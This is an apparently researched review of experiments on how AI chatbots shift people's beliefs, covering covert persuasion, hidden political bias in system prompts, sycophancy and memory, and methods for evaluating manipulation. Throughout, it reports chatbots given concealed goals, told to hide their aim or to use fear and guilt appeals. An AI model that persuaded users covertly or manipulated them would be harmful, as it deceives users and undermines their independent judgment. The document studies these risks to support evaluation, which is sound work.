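Sheen argues that a conversation should have a lasting effect because it makes people work through the arguments, whereas reading lets them stay passive. This is a long-standing idea in psychology. The British study tested it directly by randomly assigning people to talk or read, and the conversation's effect faded faster. Effort may still help, since some readers think hard and some people put little thought into a conversation.

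Sheen's own results on memory also fit the theory poorly. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately was not linked to greater change. If working through the reasons makes a change last, accurate memory of them should have mattered too. People may also remember a conversation vividly because it changed their mind.

### What people hear in between

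Later exposure to opposing messages could explain why the effects on American voters faded and those on conspiracy beliefs did not. A voter who talks to a pro-Harris chatbot in an election year will soon see plenty of advertising for Trump, while someone who gives up a theory about the Moon landings may hear nothing more about it for months. The lasting change in opinions on kidney sales would also fit this explanation, since hardly anyone campaigns about them.

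But this is mostly conjecture, because none of these experiments measured or controlled what people heard between surveys. The nearest test comes from human canvassing about prisons, where the effect held up poorly when people heard a counter-message. Two results in the table suggest otherwise. Prejudice towards immigrants stayed lower through the final stage of an election in which immigration was a major issue, and views on Ukraine remained more moderate while the war was constantly in the news.

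### Facts and values

Crabtree and colleagues suggest that conversations aimed at prejudice may have less durable effects than conversations that correct facts. A plausible explanation is that someone who learns that jet fuel can weaken steel without melting it loses a reason to believe a 9/11 conspiracy theory, and doesn't regain it when they stop thinking about the conversation. Opinions on immigration or taxation, however, rest on many considerations. A chatbot can briefly bring a new one to mind, but the old ones remain a month later.

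No experiment has randomly assigned people to discuss either a factual or a value question and then followed both groups to compare how long the effects last. Comparisons between studies don't support a simple division between factual beliefs and values. Researchers estimated that only about half of the reduction in belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which concerns matters of fact, remained after five weeks. Most of the smaller reduction in prejudice towards immigrants, which is not a factual belief, seems to have lasted just as long. Shifts in moral judgments have also lasted for two weeks.

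The difference may depend more on what the AI does in the conversation than on the subject. In debunking dialogues, it answers the reasons a person has given for a belief. In the British study, it mostly supplied arguments for a position chosen by the researchers. Its immediate effect was hardly any larger when it knew the person's reasons. The study does not report whether those personalised conversations had a more lasting effect, which would be the more relevant comparison here.

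## Repeated, covert and everyday exposure

Almost all the experiments so far paid people to discuss one subject with an AI for about ten minutes. In ordinary use, people open a chatbot to draft an email or look something up, politics comes up only now and then, and the same person may return hundreds of times. Chatbots might therefore influence people less than the experiments suggest, because users seldom encounter political arguments. But they might influence people more, because small effects could add up and users aren't expecting an argument.

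### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of covert influence. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its aim. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

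The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The small effect could well be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial views. Eight weeks of hidden arguments probably had at most about a third of the effect of one open conversation.

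The comparison favours the open conversation if participants answered the survey straight after it, because such effects fade. Even if its effect faded as much as the effects in the British policy experiment did over a month, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, gives the chatbot no opportunity to discuss economic policy.

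How much this explains depends on how often the policy came up. If only one user in ten ever mentioned it, an average effect of 0.034 across the whole group would mean an effect of 0.34 among those who heard the arguments, about as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that the arguments hardly worked. This difference matters because a company would find it easier to make its chatbot raise a subject more often than to make weak arguments persuasive.

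The arguments were probably weaker too. Chatbots persuade best when they supply a lot of relevant information, but users would soon notice the persuasion if a chatbot answered a passing question about prices with 20 facts against a policy. Users who wanted something else may have skimmed past the political remarks. People in the open conversation could tell what the researchers hoped for, so some of the 21 points may reflect politeness.

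The result is also about one economic policy, and it may not apply to subjects such as health or relationships, where users create their own exposure by constantly raising the subject with chatbots.

### Chatbots with a concealed political bias

A concealed bias in an AI model can change people's opinions within minutes when a task requires them to discuss the subject with it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants did not know about the bias. Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, quotes one of the hidden instructions added to each message: "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat."

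In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. Compared with Democrats who used the neutral model, those who used the conservative model became more favourable towards subjects that conservatives usually support, and those who used the liberal model became less favourable towards them.

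In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They drew up a budget, asked the chatbot for feedback and then revised it. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points (2.4 to 9.0) and raised veterans' share by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3) and raised education's by 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4). All four changes differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral model.

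These effects are large for a conversation that averaged five exchanges, but the conditions made persuasion easier. Most people have no settled view on covenant marriage, and in the budget task 48% of participants asked the AI for its opinion. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. Their result fits the idea that the eight-week experiment found so little because the topic seldom came up, although the models, topics and instructions also differed.

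About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised afterwards that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning about political bias weakens persuasion by about a quarter. But their participants read the warning before the conversation and could argue back, whereas some of Fisher and colleagues' participants may have recognised the bias only when a survey question raised the possibility. Fisher and colleagues' study could also have missed a difference of that size, because each group in the comparison had only about 100 people.

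### Influence without an instruction to persuade

An AI can also shift opinions when nobody has told it to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two versions, the researchers told the model to hold one of these positions if it was tenable, but not to change anyone's mind. In a third, they gave it no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead. The analysis included 616 people, who rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

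| Position given to the AI | Shift relative to the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" (0.65 to 1.27) |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" (0.14 to 0.62) |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" (0.10 to 0.64) |

The largest shift would be almost 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o moved British policy opinions by about 9 points when researchers did tell it to persuade. The topics differ, but the similarity suggests that telling a model to persuade may add little once it has a position to defend. The inform-only version of the debunking dialogue worked as well as the standard one, which is consistent with this.

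The shift that occurred when the model had no assigned position is more relevant to everyday use. Frantzi and colleagues attribute it to a tendency the model acquired in training. GPT-4o brought new facts or examples into 73% of these conversations, and its arguments were better when it defended the feminist position. When it was told to argue that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite.

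The control group spoke briefly and alone, so the difference could come partly from discussing gender equality with anyone for ten minutes, or from a reluctance to sound hostile to feminism after a friendly talk about it. Comparison conversations with an informed human, or with a model that leans the other way by default, would help separate these explanations. The researchers didn't check whether the shift lasted.

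Reading a summary is a still more ordinary use of AI. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues in which 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request. Nobody intended the summaries to persuade. Participants then gave their views on strikes and on using school curricula to promote social justice, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

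Readers' opinions averaged 3.57 after the AI summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia, a gap equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers describe this as a latent liberal bias in the model. The result shows that the two texts left readers with different opinions, but it can't show which text was slanted, because Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard.

Other readers received summaries that the researchers had deliberately slanted through emphasis and tone while keeping the facts accurate. The liberal versions shifted the views of readers of all political leanings, while the conservative versions mainly shifted the views of conservatives. Karell chose obscure events on purpose, and expects that summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not have changed readers' views.

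Not every study finds an effect of neutral use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared conversations in which a model gave information with conversations in which it was told to argue for a side. Only the conversations in which it argued for a side changed people's positions. The estimate for the informational conversations was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

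The effect of everyday answers therefore seems to range from zero to a few points. It probably depends on the model's slant on the subject and how much the user already knows, but no experiment has varied both.

### Getting people to talk to a political chatbot

A campaign that wants to openly persuade voters with a chatbot has to get them to start a conversation with it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what this costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*.

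Two experiments compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material. In the first, with 5,198 Americans, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that unauthorised immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support for this and related policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 after a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer Claude model. So once people were paying attention, these chatbots had no clear advantage over a good video.

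The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. They calculated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost per contact by the chance that a contact changes someone's mind. For the chatbot, they put that chance at 5%, roughly the share of people still persuaded in the follow-up to the first experiment.

| Method | Cost per contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
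|---|---|---|
| Social media advertisement for the chatbot | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of how Chen and colleagues discounted the results. People in an experiment have to watch a video attentively, whereas on YouTube they may look away, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The table uses 1% for the video and 100% for the chatbot. With the median answer instead, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods:

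$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) = $7.14.

The researchers deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the chatbot, and say that these may overstate its real-world effect. People who came from social media did engage less than the paid survey-takers. The $53 figure includes people who typed only one message. Counting only those who typed at least two would raise it to about $73.

The number of people willing to talk limits how many voters can be persuaded more than money does. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation with at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. The survey panel is cheaper per voter, but it has only about 110,000 active members in the United States.

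Text messages did little better in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one firm's 3 million texts led to just over 35,000 conversations with an AI, a rate of 1.2%. The people who reply are probably more interested in politics than those who don't, and may be harder to persuade.

These low rates help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI's influence in the real world. That influence should be visible if AI persuades better than expert humans and every campaign can use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects that turning persuasive ability into real influence will be hard. The lack of visible influence is good evidence against very large effects. But an unannounced shift of a point or two among a chatbot's users would be hard to distinguish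 from ordinary polling error, so one could have happened without being reported.

A company whose assistant people already use every day doesn't have to pay to recruit them for each conversation, and it can change how the assistant answers all of them at once. The results on concealed bias and ordinary answers are therefore a better guide to its potential influence than the price of a campaign conversation.

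### Do small effects add up?

Karell suggests that the modest effect of one AI summary could accumulate over many uses. Whether it does depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose that a weekly conversation always adds the same amount, *e*, and that a fixed share, *r*, of the accumulated effect survives until the next week. After many weeks, the total levels off at

*e* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If 40% of an effect remains after a month, as in the British experiment, about 80% remains after each week. At that rate, the total effect of weekly conversations can't exceed about five times the effect of one. If each conversation had an effect of 2.5 points, the size of the summary effect, the total would level off at about 12 points. This estimate is generous, because people would probably respond less to the tenth similar argument than to the first. The eight-week experiment suggests that in practice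 the total can stay close to zero, at least when the subject comes up only by chance.

Few studies have followed the same people through several conversations. For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults talk with one of four AI models once a week for four weeks. Each participant kept to one subject, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and each conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers call these conversations persuasive, but they gave the AI no conclusion to argue for. They hid an instruction in the first message of each session to point out fallacies in the user's arguments, and instructions in later messages not to let the user change the subject. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and on-screen cards encouraged them to challenge it.

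After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Carrillo and colleagues have published all 3,080 conversations, so others can study whether people report less change each week as the arguments become familiar.

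The data can't show how much the AI changed anyone's beliefs, because there was no control conversation and people are poor judges of how much they have been persuaded. Someone who says their view moved by 30 out of 100 might give the same answer on an ordinary survey before and after the conversation. Dropout was also severe, with only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered (29%) in the final data.

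### Memory, warmth and agreement

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a chatbot's influence can build up over months without any argument, because the chatbot remembers the user, is warm towards them and agrees with them. Memory lets an idea from one conversation return in the next as something already settled. Warmth gives the user a reason to come back and confide more. Agreement means the user doesn't hear the objections that a friend or relative might raise. Each conversation then starts where the last one ended, so the effect might not fade between conversations as it does after a single session.

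The concern comes mainly from reports of delusions. Clinicians and journalists have described people who became convinced of something untrue, such as that they had a special mission, during long and intense use of a chatbot that went along with the idea. These reports are reason to study the problem, and transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but neither can establish how common such delusions are or what caused them. A person who is becoming unwell may sleep less, withdraw from others and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. Morrin and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

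Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis separately, and mostly by studying what the AI writes or how users feel about it.

The best evidence on memory comes from an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, described in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). After the midterms, 167 people in five closely contested states sent the same political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory changed the political slant of the answers by more than ChatGPT's normal variation from one run to the next (0.16 standard deviations). The answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, but this could be chance (p = 0.07). The audit did not measure whether the answers affected anyone's views.

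Agreement clearly makes a chatbot more appealing, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies also left people feeling more in the right than critical ones did. In the voice conversations about feminism, people felt more positive and thought the AI more persuasive when it was sycophantic, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy affects how a conversation feels but not people's opinions. The evidence that it doesn't affect opinions is thin, because a second AI judged about nine in ten of the conversations to be sycophantic, which left only around 40 for comparison. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so the study could have missed an effect as large as that of the whole conversation without an assigned position.

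Agreement might instead make people more extreme. Fisher and colleagues write that a model sharing a participant's politics produced especially strong shifts, but their results on opinions give this little support. Two of the four comparisons with the neutral model were significant when the model and the participant were on the same side, as were three of the four when they were on opposite sides. People who already agree have less room to move on a scale with fixed ends, so their answers may not show that they have become more certain.

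Neither of the longer studies tests the hypothesis, because the AI challenged the user in both. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment always opposed the person's existing view, and the Italian participants talked to an AI that looked for their mistakes. To test the effect of accumulating agreement, researchers would have to give people a warm, agreeable chatbot with memory for months, compare it with a less agreeable one, and measure certainty as well as opinion. They would also need safeguards for participants who became unwell.

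Even then, an average could hide the rare harms that worry clinicians most. If prolonged agreement harmed one user in a thousand, a trial the size of the eight-week experiment, with about 1,050 people using each chatbot, would include about one such person.

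## How to evaluate an AI system's influence on beliefs

An evaluator needs a standard for judging whether a change in belief was good, as well as a way to measure its size. If a debunking dialogue lowers one person's belief in a false theory from 80 to 67 and a promoting dialogue raises another's from 50 to 63, both effects are 13 points, but only the first person is better informed. Three standards seem reasonable: whether the resulting belief is accurate, whether the AI used fair means, and whether the person endorses the change later.

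### Accuracy

Accuracy is the natural standard for conspiracy beliefs, since a lower rating of a false theory is closer to the truth, but it is harder to apply when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the evidence supports about 50% confidence that an epidemic began with a laboratory leak, and an AI persuades someone to lower their confidence from 65% to 30%. The person started 15 points away from what the evidence supports and ended 20 points away. An evaluation has to include open questions and true conspiracies to measure how often debunking makes beliefs less accurate. The 2024 experiments included too few of these to determine that.

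An evaluator can check whether the factual beliefs behind a participant's punitive attitude became more accurate. These include beliefs about whether burglary is rising, how long burglars spend in prison and whether longer sentences prevent burglary. The evaluator cannot check a participant's view of how much punishment a burglar deserves in the same way, because two people could learn the same correct figures and want different sentences without either being mistaken.

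### Fair means

An evaluator can judge how an AI system persuades people without knowing which beliefs are correct. Fair persuasion uses true claims, discloses its aim and doesn't exploit a person's weaknesses. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and call this *process harm*. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the person's beliefs or actions change in a way that harms them.

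By this standard, debunking dialogues have a mixed record. The AI's claims in the 2024 experiments were almost all true, but participants in the standard *Just the Facts* dialogue were told that the AI was neutral when it had been instructed to change their minds. Disclosing that aim made little difference to the effect in that study, so debunkers have little to lose by being open about it.

The same tests apply to punitive attitudes, whichever side the AI takes. An evaluator with no view on what burglars deserve can still check whether the AI invented a crime figure, hid its aim or exploited someone's fear after a break-in. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgments had instructions never to reveal its aim, so it fails whether it argued for strictness or leniency.

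Emotional appeals are harder to judge. A truthful account of how a burglary affected its victim is relevant to how serious burglary is, but it may also frighten the reader. Akbulut and colleagues list eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. Counting these cues gives a useful warning, but an evaluator still has to decide whether the fear was relevant to the question.

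### Endorsement after the fact

People can be pleased with a change in their beliefs even when they were misled, and they gave good ratings to an AI that promoted conspiracy theories. Their approval means little until they know what the AI was trying to do, which of its claims were false and what the other side would have argued. After those conversations, a correcting AI gave people much of this information, and they typically did not stand by the change, although this AI was also trying to persuade them.

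Endorsement matters more for punitive attitudes, because they have no factually correct answer. Two weeks after a conversation about sentencing, researchers could show participants their ratings from before and after it, tell them which side the AI had argued for and present the best opposing arguments. They could then ask participants which rating they stand by. But people would judge the change using their new attitude, so someone who has become more punitive may approve of the change for that reason. Asking the control group the same question about the small shifts in its own ratings would show how often people simply prefer their latest answer.

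Accuracy, fair means and informed endorsement can conflict as standards. A person might endorse a false belief, or come to a true one because they were told a lie. For conspiracy beliefs, it makes sense to start with accuracy and treat unfair means as a separate fault. An evaluation of influence on punitive attitudes has to rely mostly on fair means and informed endorsement.

### Comparing AI with public deliberation

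In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose *deliberative polls* as another standard for questions that facts don't settle. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens rate policies, read balanced briefing material, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and rate the policies again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds. If an AI shifts opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think its influence is benign.

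In one study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six leading models about either policies covered in earlier deliberative polls or travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Across 65 proposals, average opinion after the policy conversations shifted in broadly the same direction as it had in the polls (p = 0.02 for questions on American politics and 0.01 for questions on chatbots). Conversations about travel showed no such pattern.

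The AI conversations only partly matched the polls, which had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The conversations left the gap about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

The comparison also doesn't show how a chatbot changed people's views. A chatbot could produce the same average shift with invented facts. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, that old polls go out of date, and that an AI might sometimes influence people for the better where a poll would not. They therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls. None of the 65 proposals concerns crime or sentencing, so the benchmark can't yet be used for punitive attitudes. A deliberative poll on sentencing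 would make that possible.

### What to measure

A sound evaluation needs several measurements, because each can reveal a problem that the others miss.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Arguments in both directions | The model argues better for one side |
| A control conversation | Ratings would have changed anyway |
| Accuracy of the AI's claims | The AI persuades with falsehoods |
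| Spillover | The conversation also changed beliefs it did not address |
| Behaviour | People act differently, or don't, after their views change |
| Follow-up | The effect fades or lasts |
| Conversations with no instruction to persuade | The model shifts opinions by default |

An evaluation of influence on punitive attitudes could randomly assign people to four groups. An AI would argue for harsher sentences in the first group, argue for more lenient ones in the second, discuss sentencing without arguing for either in the third, and talk about something unrelated in the fourth. Randomising the direction of the argument would avoid the Hong Kong experiment's problem with regression to the mean. Participants would rate specific criminal sentences, estimate crime statistics and later decide whether to sign a real petition.

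Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the broadest evaluations so far, testing the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with an AI that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Others talked with one that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest read cards with arguments. The researchers then measured behaviour as well as beliefs, for instance by asking people to give up part of a bonus payment to support their choice.

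When the AI was instructed to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, although the individual cues were not randomised. How often an AI uses manipulative cues is therefore a poor guide to their effect, so evaluators have to measure both.

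Results also varied by subject and country. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model only on American politics can't assume the result holds for other subjects or countries.

The design has three limitations. The cards favoured one side, so the comparison shows how much more persuasive the conversation was than one-sided reading, not the conversation's total influence. For example, on supplements, the AI with only a hidden goal strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did, but it may still have influenced them. The experiments measured beliefs and behaviour in the same session as the conversation, with no later survey. Both versions of the AI had a goal, so neither shows what the model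 does when nobody gives it one.

The choice of prompt can change the result too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans on the minimum wage and college fees for unauthorised immigrants. In the first experiment, an instruction to persuade with information made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's effect but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The same instruction had worked best in the large British study. An evaluator who tries only one prompt could badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

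### Human persuaders as a yardstick

Comparing an AI with human persuaders shows how much it adds to the influence that campaigns can already buy, but not whether that influence is good. The result depends heavily on how new the AI is. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and humans (g = 0.02, p = 0.53). Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 came from single messages rather than conversations. The estimates also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system, especially a current one.

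More recent models are more persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, AI conversations raised support for lower college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. An earlier study by the same team had found no clear difference between the two. The comparison slightly favours the AI because people spent more time with it than with the video.

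*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and five groups of people argue for the same British policies, and offered cash prizes to the best human persuaders. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

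| Human persuaders | Effect net of control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The result may not apply to speech, where no one can deliver 300 words at once, or to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

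Participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (r = 0.05). Evaluators therefore have to check the claims themselves, and a truth constraint is useful because it doesn't depend on users noticing falsehoods.

The final experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Because the donations were real money, they are better evidence than stated intentions. But the sum was small, people had only just received it, and canvassers don't usually work by typing.

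Most of the influence later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. The AI's lead over humans was still statistically significant, but it was only 1.5 points. About 4.5 months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A developer that reported only the immediate results would give a very different impression of its model's influence.

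### How many people an evaluation needs

Small lasting effects are expensive to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

*n* per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ effect².

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The 16 comes from asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16. With a standard deviation of 25, a typical figure for a 0–100 scale, the variance is 625. An immediate effect of 5 points then needs

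16 × 625 ÷ 25 = 400 people per group.

If 40% of the effect persists, 2 points remain, and detecting them needs

16 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,500 people per group.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Because the effect has shrunk to two-fifths of its original size, the study has to be more than six times as large. Each group needs 2,500 people who answer the follow-up. If a third drop out, each group must start with 3,750, and the four-group evaluation of punitive attitudes would need 15,000 people.

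Researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for each person's first rating. If first and last ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance. Each group then needs 900 people at follow-up, or 1,350 at the start. This brings the whole study down to 5,400 people, which is large but within the range of existing experiments.

Comparing models is harder. Detecting a 1-point difference between two models requires 10,000 people per group without the adjustment. Studies of ordinary size can also miss differences that matter. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 people per group for each subject after combining the three countries, which by the same formula is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3 points on a rating scale. Their main results used yes-or-no measures, such as whether people switched sides, which are usually less sensitive. So the instructions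 to manipulate may have made the AI somewhat more persuasive about policy without the experiment showing it.

### Can models replace human participants?

An evaluation would be far cheaper if a second AI could read a conversation and predict how much it had changed the person's mind. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the AI had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as encouraging risky investments) or helpful. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

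The researchers first tried existing tools for detecting manipulative language. Only one of the nine measures they tested was significantly related to how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). These tools can still be useful for detecting unfair means, but they don't measure effects, so finding no manipulative language in a conversation is not evidence that it left people's beliefs unchanged.

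Next, four language models read each transcript and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, which is better than chance, but the typical error was 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the real changes. The best model did slightly better than that, and the others hardly did better at all. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the correlation, since the models were given each person's first rating.

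An evaluator mostly needs to predict the average change, which the models did better than predicting each person's change. Their average errors ranged from about 3 points too high to 2 points too low. That might be accurate enough to detect an immediate effect of 13 points, but not to measure the 2 points that could remain months later. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so their data can't show whether a model could predict which changes last.

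These predictions also relied on transcripts of conversations with real people. A developer who wanted to use no participants would have to simulate the human side too, and simulated people behave differently. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with synthetic participants than in those with real ones. For now, models can help developers choose which conversations or versions of a system to test, but developers still need human participants to find out whether beliefs changed.

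### What developers promise and the law requires

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework, which determines which dangerous capabilities it tests models for. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the risks it was still researching. An outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the decision seemed reasonable, partly because the risk is vague and hard to test before release.

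A rule against manipulation in OpenAI's Model Spec can't show whether a model follows it. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly. The company was preparing a new Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published that September, still used the 2025 version to judge the company's newest model.

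OpenAI does address manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 on how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework covers attempts to distort people's behaviour, such as influence operations and election interference. It sets out three levels of capability for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, with examples of each, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

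There is a good argument for monitoring, because a laboratory test can't show how often a subject comes up in ordinary use, and the experiment with eight weeks of covert exposure suggests that this frequency matters a great deal. Monitoring may also reveal a network of accounts spreading the same story. But chat logs record only what people and the AI wrote, not what users believed beforehand or would have believed without the AI. To learn that, a company could randomly give consenting users different versions of its model and survey them all later.

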